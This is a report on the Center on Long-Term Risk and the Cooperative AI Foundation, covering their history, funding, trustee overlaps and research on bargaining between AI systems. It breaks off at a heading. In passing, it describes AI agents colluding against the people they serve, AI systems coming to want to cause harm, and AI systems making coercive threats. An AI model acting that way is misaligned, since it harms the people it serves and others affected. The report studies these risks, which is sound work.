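# The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation

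## The two organisations and the problem they share

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research charity in London that works to prevent futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that funds research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and how they can help people to cooperate. CLR is eight years older. Both have taken money from the same Swiss nonprofit, and both work on the problem that capable agents with partly conflicting interests can end up in an outcome they would all have given something up to avoid. This overlap raises the question of how far CLR shaped CAIF and the research field around it, and where their goals differ.

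### The Center on Long-Term Risk

Volunteers started the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. It spent nothing that year and $28,422 the next, according to its *Transparency* page. Until the end of 2021, CLR had no legal existence of its own and was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that grew out of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. An independent UK charity then took over CLR's operations.

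The group adopted its new name on 6 March 2020. In the announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name confusing and grandiose for a small research group, and added that UK law protects the word "institute". The staff left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. The rebranding reflected a change of strategy. The group had moved to London, hired Jesse Clifton as research director and decided to build a research community around s-risks.

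The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk, defines an s-risk as a risk of "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, which sets a very high threshold. A terrible war on one planet does not qualify if the future probably holds vastly more suffering anyway. Human extinction is not in itself an s-risk either, though it may be a catastrophe for other reasons. The standard case is closer to the one in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), in which a large share of all future sentient beings are stuck in intense misery with no way out.

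This priority rests on an ethical view stated on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page. CLR holds that even large amounts of happiness do not easily make up for extreme suffering, and that the suffering of animals and possible artificial minds counts too. It is also committed to cooperating with people who hold other values.

In 2022 most research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was about conflict between AI systems, but its work in 2026 is more mixed. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two streams of work. One is about "model personas", the characters that language models take on in training, and especially malevolent ones. The other is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents negotiate that leave none of them worse off, however they would have negotiated without the changes. Only the second stream is directly about bargaining between AI systems,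 and CLR reported that a staff shortage was holding it back. CLR also makes grants and runs a summer fellowship for new researchers.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) became public on 4 May 2021 in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, by Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield and three colleagues. According to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where one of the six works, the commentary argued that AI needed more research on cooperative games, norms and the social tools that help people cooperate, and that AI researchers would have to learn from psychology, law, history and economics. An early CAIF web page described a planned charity with an initial commitment of $15 million. CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* page, and a registered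 charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Commission's *Governance* page.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission is to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. The mission gives no special priority to suffering. On its website, the foundation describes cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but acknowledges that the idea still needs a full definition. "Advanced AI" covers the systems of the next 10 to 20 years and the networks of people around them.

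Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them do harm. Understanding others makes it easier to deceive them, and an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. CAIF therefore says it wants differential progress, meaning faster advances in abilities that raise everyone's welfare across many settings than in abilities that are equally useful for manipulation or coercion. By 2026 it had also broadened its description of the goal. In the job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2026) wrote of understanding and controlling the extent to which AI systems cooperate. This wording allows for reducing cooperation in some cases, such as between AI agents that might collude against the people they serve.

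Most of CAIF's work consists of giving money and bringing people together. It makes research grants, supports doctoral students through fellowships, and runs workshops, online seminars and summer schools. At the second summer school, in 2024, 74% of attendees said that it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in the field, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. That is a measure of enthusiasm, and CAIF itself wrote that it was too early to judge the long-term impact of many of its grants. Its largest joint venture so far is recent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invited proposals on the risks of large populations of interacting AI agents, with up to $1 million for a single project. (ARIA is a British government agency that funds research.)

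The Swiss nonprofit behind both charities started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, a name that had appeared in the forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry by March 2025. The existential risks it tries to reduce include conflict, and the forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry mentions cooperative AI as one way to reduce it.

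### How two sensible agents end in the worst outcome

Intelligent agents can end up in conflict even when both sides can see that a fight will leave them worse off than a deal. A small game shows how. Two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to accept an even split or demand more. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B accepts | B demands |
|---|---|---|
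| A accepts | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A demands | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

This is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want to avoid the bottom right corner, but each wants to be the one who gets 3. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

A does better by demanding if it knows that B will accept (3 rather than 2), and by accepting if it knows that B will demand (1 rather than −10). A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will demand with probability p, accepting brings A an average of 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, while demanding brings 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p. Demanding is better on average whenever p is below 1/12, about 8%.

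Now suppose that A is 95% sure that B will yield, and B is 95% sure that A will. Both demand, and both get −10. Neither of them made an error of arithmetic. Each did the best thing given its belief about the other, and the two beliefs could not both come true. The result is a cooperation failure: an outcome that is worse for every party than another outcome they could have reached. (A split of 3 and 1 may be unfair, but it is not a cooperation failure, because every other outcome would leave the winner with less.)

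Higher stakes make the agents more careful, up to a point. If the −10 payoff becomes −100, demanding is worthwhile only if p is below 1/102. But higher stakes also give each agent more to gain from committing to a demand first. If A visibly binds itself to a demand before B moves, B's best reply is to give in and take 1. Both agents can work this out, so both have a reason to bind themselves early, and if they do so at the same moment, they crash.

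The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda describes a version of this problem with AI systems. Each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. If an AI makes its commitment revocable, it can drop its demand when it finds an incompatible one, but an opponent who knows this will demand more. An AI that foresees this may prefer to keep its commitment irrevocable.

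AI bargainers could have subtler options than these. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a negotiator, Alice, whose program can examine that of her counterpart, Bob. If she can prove that Bob would eventually give way, she demands everything. Otherwise she insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. Conditional strategies like this can avoid some collisions between rigid demands, an advantage over two drivers who cannot read each other's minds. But an agent might not want others to know that it is flexible, because an opponent like Alice would then leave it with nothing.

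### Faithful agents, and the route to s-risks

Much AI safety research is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its owner or developer wants. The game shows why alignment may not be enough. If the payoffs go to the agents' owners, a perfectly faithful agent that expects the other side to yield will demand, because its owner then gets 3 instead of 2. Two faithful agents with different owners can end up with −10, just as two selfish agents can.

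In a post of March 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed five causes of conflict between intelligent agents, and only the last could count as a failure of alignment:

- uncertainty about how determined or how strong the other side is, when each has a motive to exaggerate
- the lack of any credible way to commit to an agreement
- faulty observation, so that one side punishes a betrayal that never took place
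- incompatible commitments, as in the game above
- no wish to find an agreement, or an outright wish to harm the other side

Greater intelligence should help with the first four, since an agent that finds ways to cooperate usually gets more of what it wants. But CLR argues that it might not remove them, because each party in a contest has reasons to hide what it knows and intends, so even a very clever observer may lack the data to tell a bluff from a real threat. The post acknowledged that some very smart people disagreed, and it did not try to settle the matter.

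A related objection is that humans could leave the problem to better AI assistants later. CLR agreed that such assistants would be better placed to solve it, but replied that alignment might fail before anyone had trustworthy ones. It also argued that even well-aligned early systems would have to bargain with each other over the design of their successors, possibly with little time. This seems a fair reason to do some work early, though it is a weaker reason to think that today's work will transfer to future systems.

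Most conflicts destroy things without creating suffering on a cosmic scale. CLR thinks conflict could lead to s-risks mainly through threats. Someone who wants a concession will threaten to do whatever the other side most wants to prevent, and if the other side cares about the welfare of others, that means threatening to make others suffer. If the target refuses and the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, the suffering happens, although neither side wanted it for its own sake. In the preface to its research agenda, CLR argued that such threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It pointed to the Cold War as a precedent for the danger.

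Harm could also come from agents that want to cause it. Some humans seem to value hurting others, and evolutionary theorists have explained this as a by-product of punishing rivals or signalling toughness. CLR suspects that training many AI agents in competition could create similar pressures. It said it did not yet know how an AI would come to want the kind of harm that destroys welfare on a vast scale.

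The argument depends on many steps. AI systems must hold great power and come into conflict, someone must threaten to cause suffering, and the threat must fail and be carried out anyway. Nobody has measured how likely that sequence is, and CLR's case for it relies on reasoning and analogy. Someone who puts no special weight on suffering can still care about the earlier steps, because war between powerful AI systems could also kill everyone or waste much of the future's potential. CLR made this point itself in 2021, while acknowledging that its own priorities gave the clearer reason to work on catastrophic conflict. The two charities share a concern with those earlier steps.

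### Main events, 2019 to 2026

- 2019: CERR starts in Switzerland. Late in the year CLR, still under its old name, moves to London.
- Turn of 2019 to 2020: CLR publishes the agenda by Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.
- 6 March 2020: the Foundational Research Institute becomes CLR.
- 2020: Dafoe and colleagues publish *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and the first workshop on the subject takes place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.
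- 4 May 2021: the *Nature* commentary announces CAIF.
- End of 2021: CLR becomes an independent UK charity.
- July 2022: CERR becomes Polaris Ventures, later Macroscopic Ventures.
- 12 December 2022: CAIF registers as a charity.
- 19 February 2025: CAIF announces its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog*.
- April 2026: CLR publishes its agenda on safe Pareto improvements.
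- 11 June 2026: CAIF and its partners open the fund of up to $10 million.
- 8 September 2026: CAIF names Brigit Goebelbecker, of the UK AI Security Institute, as its first chief executive, as Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, reported.

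## What the records show about founding, money and people

CLR's part in founding CAIF began with an advisory role. By the end of 2020, some CLR staff were advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, on its grants. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* describes this as an opportunity to "leverage our work for further impact". CLR already had a use in mind for grant money. It planned to build a research field around bargaining between AI systems that learn, partly by making grants to outsiders, and it was talking to several universities about founding an academic institute.

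CLR could not have paid for a new field itself. Its whole budget for 2021 was $1.83 million, and the CLR Fund, its pot for outside grants, held about $577,000. CERR had far more to give. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists three investments or grants that CERR made "based in part on our recommendations":

- an investment in Anthropic, then a new AI company led by Dario Amodei
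- a commitment of $15 million to establish CAIF
- a grant of $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to establish the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer

The money for CAIF and FOCAL came to $18 million, nearly ten times CLR's budget for the year.

It is harder to judge how much the advice mattered, because CLR did not say what else led CERR to give. Both reviews also asked readers for donations, which gave CLR a reason to present its role favourably. Staff were satisfied with the size and rigour of their recommendations, but they also admitted that they had made no progress on systematic searches and had mostly looked into opportunities they heard of through their existing network.

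The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) itself belonged to that network. Its 2021 transparency page names four board members: Ruairi Donnelly (president), David Althaus (vice-president), Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. Donnelly chaired CLR's board. Althaus sat on it until December 2021, when Vollmer took over his seat. Vollmer had co-founded CLR and left its staff in June 2020. Kestenholz had been a part-time operations analyst at CLR until 2020.

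So CLR's staff were advising people they knew well at CERR, including Donnelly, who chaired the board that the staff answered to. Given these ties, CERR might have backed cooperative AI without a formal recommendation. The advice is good evidence that CLR's ideas reached CERR, but weak evidence that CAIF would not exist without that advice.

### From transition team to foundation

After CERR made its commitment, three CLR employees formed a transition team to set up CAIF. Lewis Hammond, a doctoral student at Oxford who had been a CLR summer research fellow in 2021, joined them later. At the start of 2022, CLR's operations staff were still responsible for finding a long-term way to run CAIF's operations.

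CLR's review did not name the three employees or describe their work. They may have shaped CAIF's priorities or mostly handled bank accounts and contracts.

Hammond's role is clearer because it lasted. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) listed Hammond as the contact for enquiries on its *Announcements* page, which dates from before it accepted grant applications. Hammond then served as acting executive director, and in 2023 became research director in a two-person executive team with a new managing director, David Norman. The executive team decides on smaller grants, so Hammond has had a direct say in what CAIF funds. But one summer fellowship is weak evidence that someone represents CLR, since it lasted only a few months and CLR took 14 fellows that year.

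Dafoe and his co-authors made the scientific case for CAIF in the *Nature* commentary, and Dafoe became CAIF's first chair. On its early web page, CAIF thanked CERR for the money and did not mention CLR. The two groups had some connection, since Dafoe also co-wrote a 2021 paper with Clifton and other CLR researchers on how AI systems might disagree about what is fair.

### The lab at Carnegie Mellon

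CLR's influence is easier to trace at FOCAL than at CAIF. The lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. Conitzer had been working on such questions with Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at CLR from 2016 to 2018. In 2020 the two presented a paper on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to negotiation that leave no party worse off. According to CLR, Oesterheld developed some of the paper's main ideas while working there, when CLR still had its old name.

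The CLR Fund gave Oesterheld a scholarship for graduate study in 2021, the year that CERR paid for the lab. CLR's *Team* page now describes Oesterheld as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, FOCAL's assistant director, an adviser to CLR and a mentor to its summer fellows. Emery Cooper, a lead researcher at CLR until August 2023, was writing a paper with Oesterheld in 2022.

CAIF's first major grant was $500,000 for the lab, on top of CERR's $3 million. The accounts do not make clear how CAIF paid this. They show £308,855 going to Carnegie Mellon in 2023, but do not name the lab or the project. Conitzer, who heads the lab, is also one of CAIF's advisers.

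FOCAL is therefore the best evidence for CLR as a source of both ideas and people, but it is not a branch of CLR. Conitzer, who runs the lab, was an established professor before the grant, and a university lab has its own reasons to pursue a question that proves fruitful.

### Who has sat on the boards

Four people have held senior posts at CLR and at the Swiss funder, and two of them have also been trustees of CAIF.

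| | CLR | CERR, later Polaris and Macroscopic | CAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | Chair in 2021; left the board on 3 July 2023 | President in 2021 | Founding trustee; resigned on 6 June 2025 |
| David Althaus | Board member until December 2021 | Vice-president in 2021 | – |
| Jonas Vollmer | Co-founder and former co-director; trustee from 2021 until at least the end of 2024 | Board member in 2021; later co-led Macroscopic | – |
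| Jesse Clifton | Executive director from August 2023 to January 2025; trustee by mid-2026 | Grantmaker since 2025 | Trustee since 6 June 2025 |

Donnelly's position in 2021 was the most powerful of these. Donnelly chaired the charity that gave the advice, presided over the nonprofit that received it, and was about to become a trustee of the foundation to be created with the money.

All five people listed as "prospective" board members on CAIF's early web page took their seats. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) described them as the founding trustees, still in charge: Dafoe, Donnelly, Amodei, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025, and Hadfield took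 over from Dafoe as chair in May. Donnelly resigned on 6 June, the day Clifton joined.

Clifton had just moved from CLR towards the funder, planning to split the working week between CLR and Polaris, lead Polaris's grants on animal welfare and help with those on AI. Clifton (2025) attributed the change to growing doubts about whether anyone can know that work on s-risks reduces suffering. By the summer of 2026, CLR's website listed Clifton as a trustee. One person again had links to all three organisations, though Clifton, as one of six trustees at CLR and one of five at CAIF, has less authority than Donnelly had.

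CLR's six trustees are Clifton, Tobias Baumann, Max Daniel, Linh Chi Nguyen, Mia Taylor and Stefan Torges. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* page for CLR showed five in April 2026, so at least one of the two newest, Clifton and Taylor, has probably joined since. Vollmer is no longer a trustee but still advises CLR.

In May 2026, the charity register listed Hadfield as chair of CAIF and Dafoe, Clifton, Thore Graepel and Audrey Tang as the other trustees. It no longer listed Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, although CAIF's website still did after Graepel joined in October 2025. Dafoe and Graepel work at Google DeepMind, Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Graepel was an author of two of the papers that launched cooperative AI as a field, according to CAIF's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

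People with a past at CLR have therefore held one seat in five, both at the start and now, and could not outvote the other trustees. Both holders of that seat also had posts at the funder, and one replaced the other on the same day. The seat looks more like the funder's than CLR's, although neither charity has described it as either. A funder's seat can have more influence than its single vote, because the other trustees know where the money comes from. The funder also had a tie to the board through Amodei's seat that did not depend on former CLR staff, because CERR had invested in Amodei's company.

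### How much of the $15 million arrived

CAIF's accounts record £6.73 million in grants received between July 2022 and the end of 2024. The 2024 instalment was $3.0 million, recorded as £2.36 million. At that exchange rate, the total is roughly $8.5 million, which would be a little over half of the original commitment.

The figure is best treated as an estimate. It leaves out anything CAIF received in its first year. The accounts identify the Swiss funder as the source for 2023 and 2024 but do not name the donor for 2022. They also record income when CAIF becomes entitled to it, which is not always when the cash arrives. At the end of 2022, £2.26 million, nearly all of that period's income, was still outstanding.

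The records also give different figures for the commitment. CAIF's website still gives it as $15 million. The 2023 accounts mention a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris, and the 2024 accounts mention one of $11.4 million from Macroscopic, which is about the same amount in dollars. The four-year commitment may be what remained of the $15 million once CAIF was running, but the accounts do not explain how the two relate.

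CAIF's dependence on Polaris is much more certain. Polaris provided all of CAIF's grant income in 2023, which was about 99% of its total income, and the share was about the same in 2024. But CAIF ended 2024 with reserves of £2.72 million, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending.

CLR's finances followed a different course.

| Accounts to the end of | CAIF's income | CAIF's spending | CLR's income | CLR's income from related parties |
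|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.42m (6 months) | £0.09m | £3.38m (18 months) | £2.73m (81%) |
| 2023 | £1.97m | £2.35m | £3.04m | £1.63m (54%) |
| 2024 | £2.37m | £1.73m | £2.31m | £0.47m (20%) |

By late 2020, CERR had promised to contribute roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. The promise extended CLR's projected reserves only from 6.5 months to 7.3. A year later, CLR credited its good financial position mainly to CERR, the funder it was advising, and warned that without continued support it "might face serious difficulties" in keeping up its work.

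At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) faced a shortfall, which it attributed to unspecified "recent events". It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the money would last six months. But in 2023, CLR took in about £1 million more than it spent.

The table's last column covers gifts from related parties, meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity, such as a shared trustee. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) and the following year's accounts do not name these donors. Polaris is an obvious candidate, and another is the Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's former parent, which was handing over its operations and donations. The falling percentages suggest that CLR came to rely less on donors with close ties to it, but they do not measure what Polaris gave. A donor can also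 drop out of the category when a shared trustee leaves, as Donnelly did in 2023.

As of October 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still listed Macroscopic as one of its four institutional donors, along with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. CLR seems to have stopped advising Macroscopic on its grants. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) acknowledged an "affiliation" with Macroscopic but described the advice as past, as the previous year's accounts had done. CLR can therefore no longer use grant advice to steer the funder as it did in 2021. Clifton's job at Macroscopic is now the more obvious way for CLR's thinking to reach the funder.

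### CAIF's grant to CLR

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) announced a grant of £74,344 to CLR for a project by Mia Taylor on "other-regarding goals", which are goals that depend on how others fare. One example is spite, where an agent wants another to do badly even if the agent itself ends up somewhat worse off.

Taylor's project is about how an AI model might pick up such a goal by accident. Developers first train a model on many examples and may then train it further with rewards. If many of the examples show behaviour that fits a certain goal, the model may be more likely to adopt that goal in the second stage. The purpose is to find training methods that favour cooperative dispositions. The topic is close to CLR's long-standing worry about AI systems that want to cause harm, and it also fits CAIF's mission, so the grant needs no special explanation.

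The people involved had overlapping roles. Taylor became CLR's interim research director early that year. According to CAIF's 2024 accounts, the trustees decide on any grant above £50,000 after a recommendation from a committee that includes outside advisers. The threshold had been £200,000 a year earlier. CAIF has given no date for the decision. If the trustees made it before 6 June 2025, the board included Donnelly, a former chair of CLR; if later, it included Clifton, who had run CLR until January.

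The Charity Commission lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest for both CAIF and CLR, but these entries confirm only that the policies exist. CAIF did not say in its announcement whether any trustee stepped aside.

The two charities have also reported their ties differently. CLR disclosed £1.63 million from related parties in 2023. CAIF reported no related-party transactions in 2023 or 2024, although Donnelly was a trustee in both years and nearly all its money came from Polaris, the nonprofit Donnelly had led in 2021. CAIF's accounts do not mention that Donnelly had led Polaris. There may be an innocent explanation, since Donnelly's role at Polaris could have changed by then, or the two charities and their auditors may have read the definition of a related party differently.

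CAIF's grant to CLR equalled about 7% of what CAIF gave out in 2024 and 3% of CLR's income that year, far too little to make CLR dependent on CAIF.

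## What the research agendas and theory show

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began to publish its research agenda, Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2019. A year later, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new field of research. Five of the paper's eight authors have since become trustees or advisers of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), so it is the closest thing CAIF has to a founding text.

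### Two agendas with different fears

Clifton aimed to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between actors with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include war, coercion, and long-running dilemmas in which everyone does what is individually sensible but all end up worse off. The agenda has six main parts: strategy and governance, credibility, peaceful bargaining, current AI systems, the people who work with or oversee AI, and the foundations of rational choice.

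One of Clifton's examples shows the kind of solution CLR was looking for. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by c. War therefore gives the first country pd − c on average and the second (1 − p)d − c. If both trust the same war simulator, they can instead let it pick the winner at random with the same odds. Their average payoffs are then pd and (1 − p)d, so each is better off by c. But they must agree on p, even though each has a motive to overstate its own chance of winning, and the loser must hand over the territory. Much of the agenda is about these two obstacles.

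The failure the Center on Long-Term Risk feared most was someone making a threat against altruistic values and then carrying it out. Clifton also asked whether a world with one dominant AI power would be safer, since that power would have nobody to fight. He noted that research on international relations made the answer less obvious.

Dafoe and colleagues had the wider aim of using AI research to help people and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare". Their examples range from motorway driving to pandemics. They thought AI researchers had paid too much attention to contests such as chess and go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By their count, 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work on such contests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

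The main part of *Open Problems* covers four capabilities, all of which can be illustrated with self-driving cars. Understanding means predicting what others will do and why, for example that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not seen the car. Communication lets a car warn those behind it of debris on the road. But communication is not enough when interests conflict, because a driver in a game of Chicken can pretend not to hear. Commitment can help in such cases. For example, a car may make room for another to cross its lane, but only if the other can commit to moving on rather than staying in front. Institutions are the rules and norms that support the other three capabilities, such as congestion charges or a system for sharing the cars' camera data.

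The failures described in *Open Problems* are mostly missed gains, some of them enormous. The paper puts the economic damage from COVID-19 in the tens of trillions of dollars and blames poor preparation partly on failures to cooperate. It also devotes a section to the harm that better cooperation could do. Criminals who trust each other are more dangerous to everyone else, and sellers who coordinate their prices cheat their customers. Coercion is harder to separate from cooperation, because knowing someone's weaknesses helps a blackmailer and because cooperation often depends on punishment, as when a contract sets a penalty for breaking it.

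Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless proposed as a starting hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They added that nuclear weapons had made their owners more careful. This is a reasonable argument about what usually happens, but it is less reassuring for CLR, which worries mainly about the one occasion on which deterrence fails.

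There is no sign in the published record that *Open Problems*, the founding text of cooperative AI, grew out of CLR's work, though the two groups may have talked privately. Its first draft dates from August 2019, four months before CLR published its agenda. Its reference list has no entry under Clifton, and its acknowledgements thank Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, two of CAIF's founding trustees, but not Clifton. Clifton did cite an earlier agenda by Dafoe on AI governance and described that agenda's interests as overlapping with CLR's. CLR later cited *Open Problems* as an example of work with motives other than s-risks (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale).

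### What each would pay for

CLR ranks work by how much it reduces the risk of the worst outcomes. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether a project would improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all", whether the work would happen anyway, and whether progress is feasible.

When a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals, Clifton replied that it changed which topics came first, and that the agenda favoured topics that people with other concerns would also find valuable. A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, thought the agenda made sense for someone who put preventing extreme suffering far above everything else, but expected most others to do more good by working directly on AI systems that do not care about people.

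A study of how to stop two AI negotiators from carrying out ruinous threats would suit both charities. A protocol that lets self-driving cars from rival makers give way to each other in heavy traffic could suit CAIF, since it might save millions of people time and money, but it would do nothing about astronomical suffering. (These are illustrations, not actual grants, and CAIF would still have to ask whether the car makers would pay for the protocol themselves.)

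### Promises that work as threats

Both charities worry that research on cooperation may also help people who want to coerce others. The game in which A and B each accept an even split or demand more shows how close the two uses are. Suppose A can bind itself to the rule "I accept if you accept, and demand if you demand". B now gets 2 by accepting and −10 by demanding, so B accepts and both get 2, but only because A has threatened to demand. The same ability lets A bind itself to demand no matter what B does, and B can then do no better than accept.

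CAIF's answer is differential progress, which means advancing helpful uses ahead of harmful ones. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues already asked which skills favour cooperation over coercion. They suggested that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, might be safer than commitments one party can make alone. They also thought cheap talk was fairly safe, because a listener who gains nothing from it can ignore it.

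CLR took up the question the following year. According to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR's researchers had begun to clarify what differential progress on cooperation would mean, and hoped the results would inform CAIF's work on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. This is evidence that CLR tried to shape CAIF's technical work, but it does not show that CLR succeeded, and CLR did not originate the question.

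The Cooperative AI Foundation now states the goal in relative terms, so a project can qualify even if it helps blackmailers a little, as long as it helps cooperation much more. The definition does not include a way to measure either effect, and for commitment devices, how the two effects compare may depend on who gets the devices first.

### Making a clash cheaper without making it likelier

Safe Pareto improvements are CLR's main candidate for a commitment that helps cooperation without helping threats. Suppose the owners of A and B leave the accept-or-demand game to delegates, and each owner loses 10 in a clash. The owners find a way to cut that loss to 2, perhaps by agreeing to keep their most destructive weapons out of any fight, but tell their delegates to keep acting as if it were still 10.

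The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands just as often. If they reach a deal, the outcome is the same as before, but if they clash, each owner loses 2 instead of 10. If the chance of a clash is q, each owner gains 8q on average, and neither can end up worse off than before.

The instruction to the delegates is essential because demanding is more tempting when a clash does less harm. The table shows one equilibrium of this game, in which each delegate demands just often enough to leave the other indifferent between accepting and demanding.

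| | Chance that each delegate demands | Chance of a clash | Average payoff to each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash costs 10 | 1/12 | 1/144 | 1.92 |
| A clash costs 2, and the delegates act on that | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1.75 |
| A clash costs 2, but the delegates act as if it cost 10 | 1/12 | 1/144 | 1.97 |

In the middle row, clashes are so much more frequent that both owners end up worse off than if they had not changed the cost.

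The owners could avoid all this by agreeing on the even split, but they may not want to. If A's owner is 95% sure that B will yield, demanding seems to be worth 2.35 on average, so a certain 2 looks worse. B's owner may think the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that an owner without this confidence might still claim it as a bargaining tactic. With the less harmful clash, each confident owner expects 2.75 instead of 2.35. Both therefore expect to gain, although their beliefs about each other cannot both be right.

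The argument depends on the assumption that delegates play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced it with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country tells its negotiators to send an unarmed leader instead of an army, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. Each country's instruction takes effect only if the other gives the same one. Each government needs to believe only that its negotiators will be as bold or as cautious as they would have been with armies. It doesn't need to predict who will back down.

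That belief is plausible if the delegates faithfully follow their instructions. But because the owners know that a clash would now be less harmful, they might choose a bolder delegate or tell it to ask for more. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent might demand 60% of a prize when it would have asked for only 50% without this protection. Its counterpart may foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni leaves open exactly what condition would reassure the counterpart.

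In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) had already made some progress on whether each agent would choose such an arrangement. They studied agents that act through computer programs that can read each other, each with a default strategy. If the defaults clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate to the same better outcome, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep their defaults. Under certain assumptions about what the agents expect of each other, every agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate, at least up to the point where it gets the lowest payoff that any efficient deal would give it. In the accept-or-demand game that payoff is 1, which is the same as for giving in and far better than −10.

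The assumptions are demanding. The programs must be able to read each other exactly, and agents must not expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers an unconditional fallback, which encourages others to exploit it.

CLR is particularly interested in these methods because of threats. An AI system could have a successor that cares slightly more about some harmless new thing than about its original goal. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the harmless thing, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. Clifton's agenda called this a surrogate goal and credited the idea to Tobias Baumann, now a trustee of CLR. DiGiovanni warns that developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. If, as a precaution, they strictly banned an AI from changing its values without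 human approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve it.

### From CLR to Carnegie Mellon and CAIF

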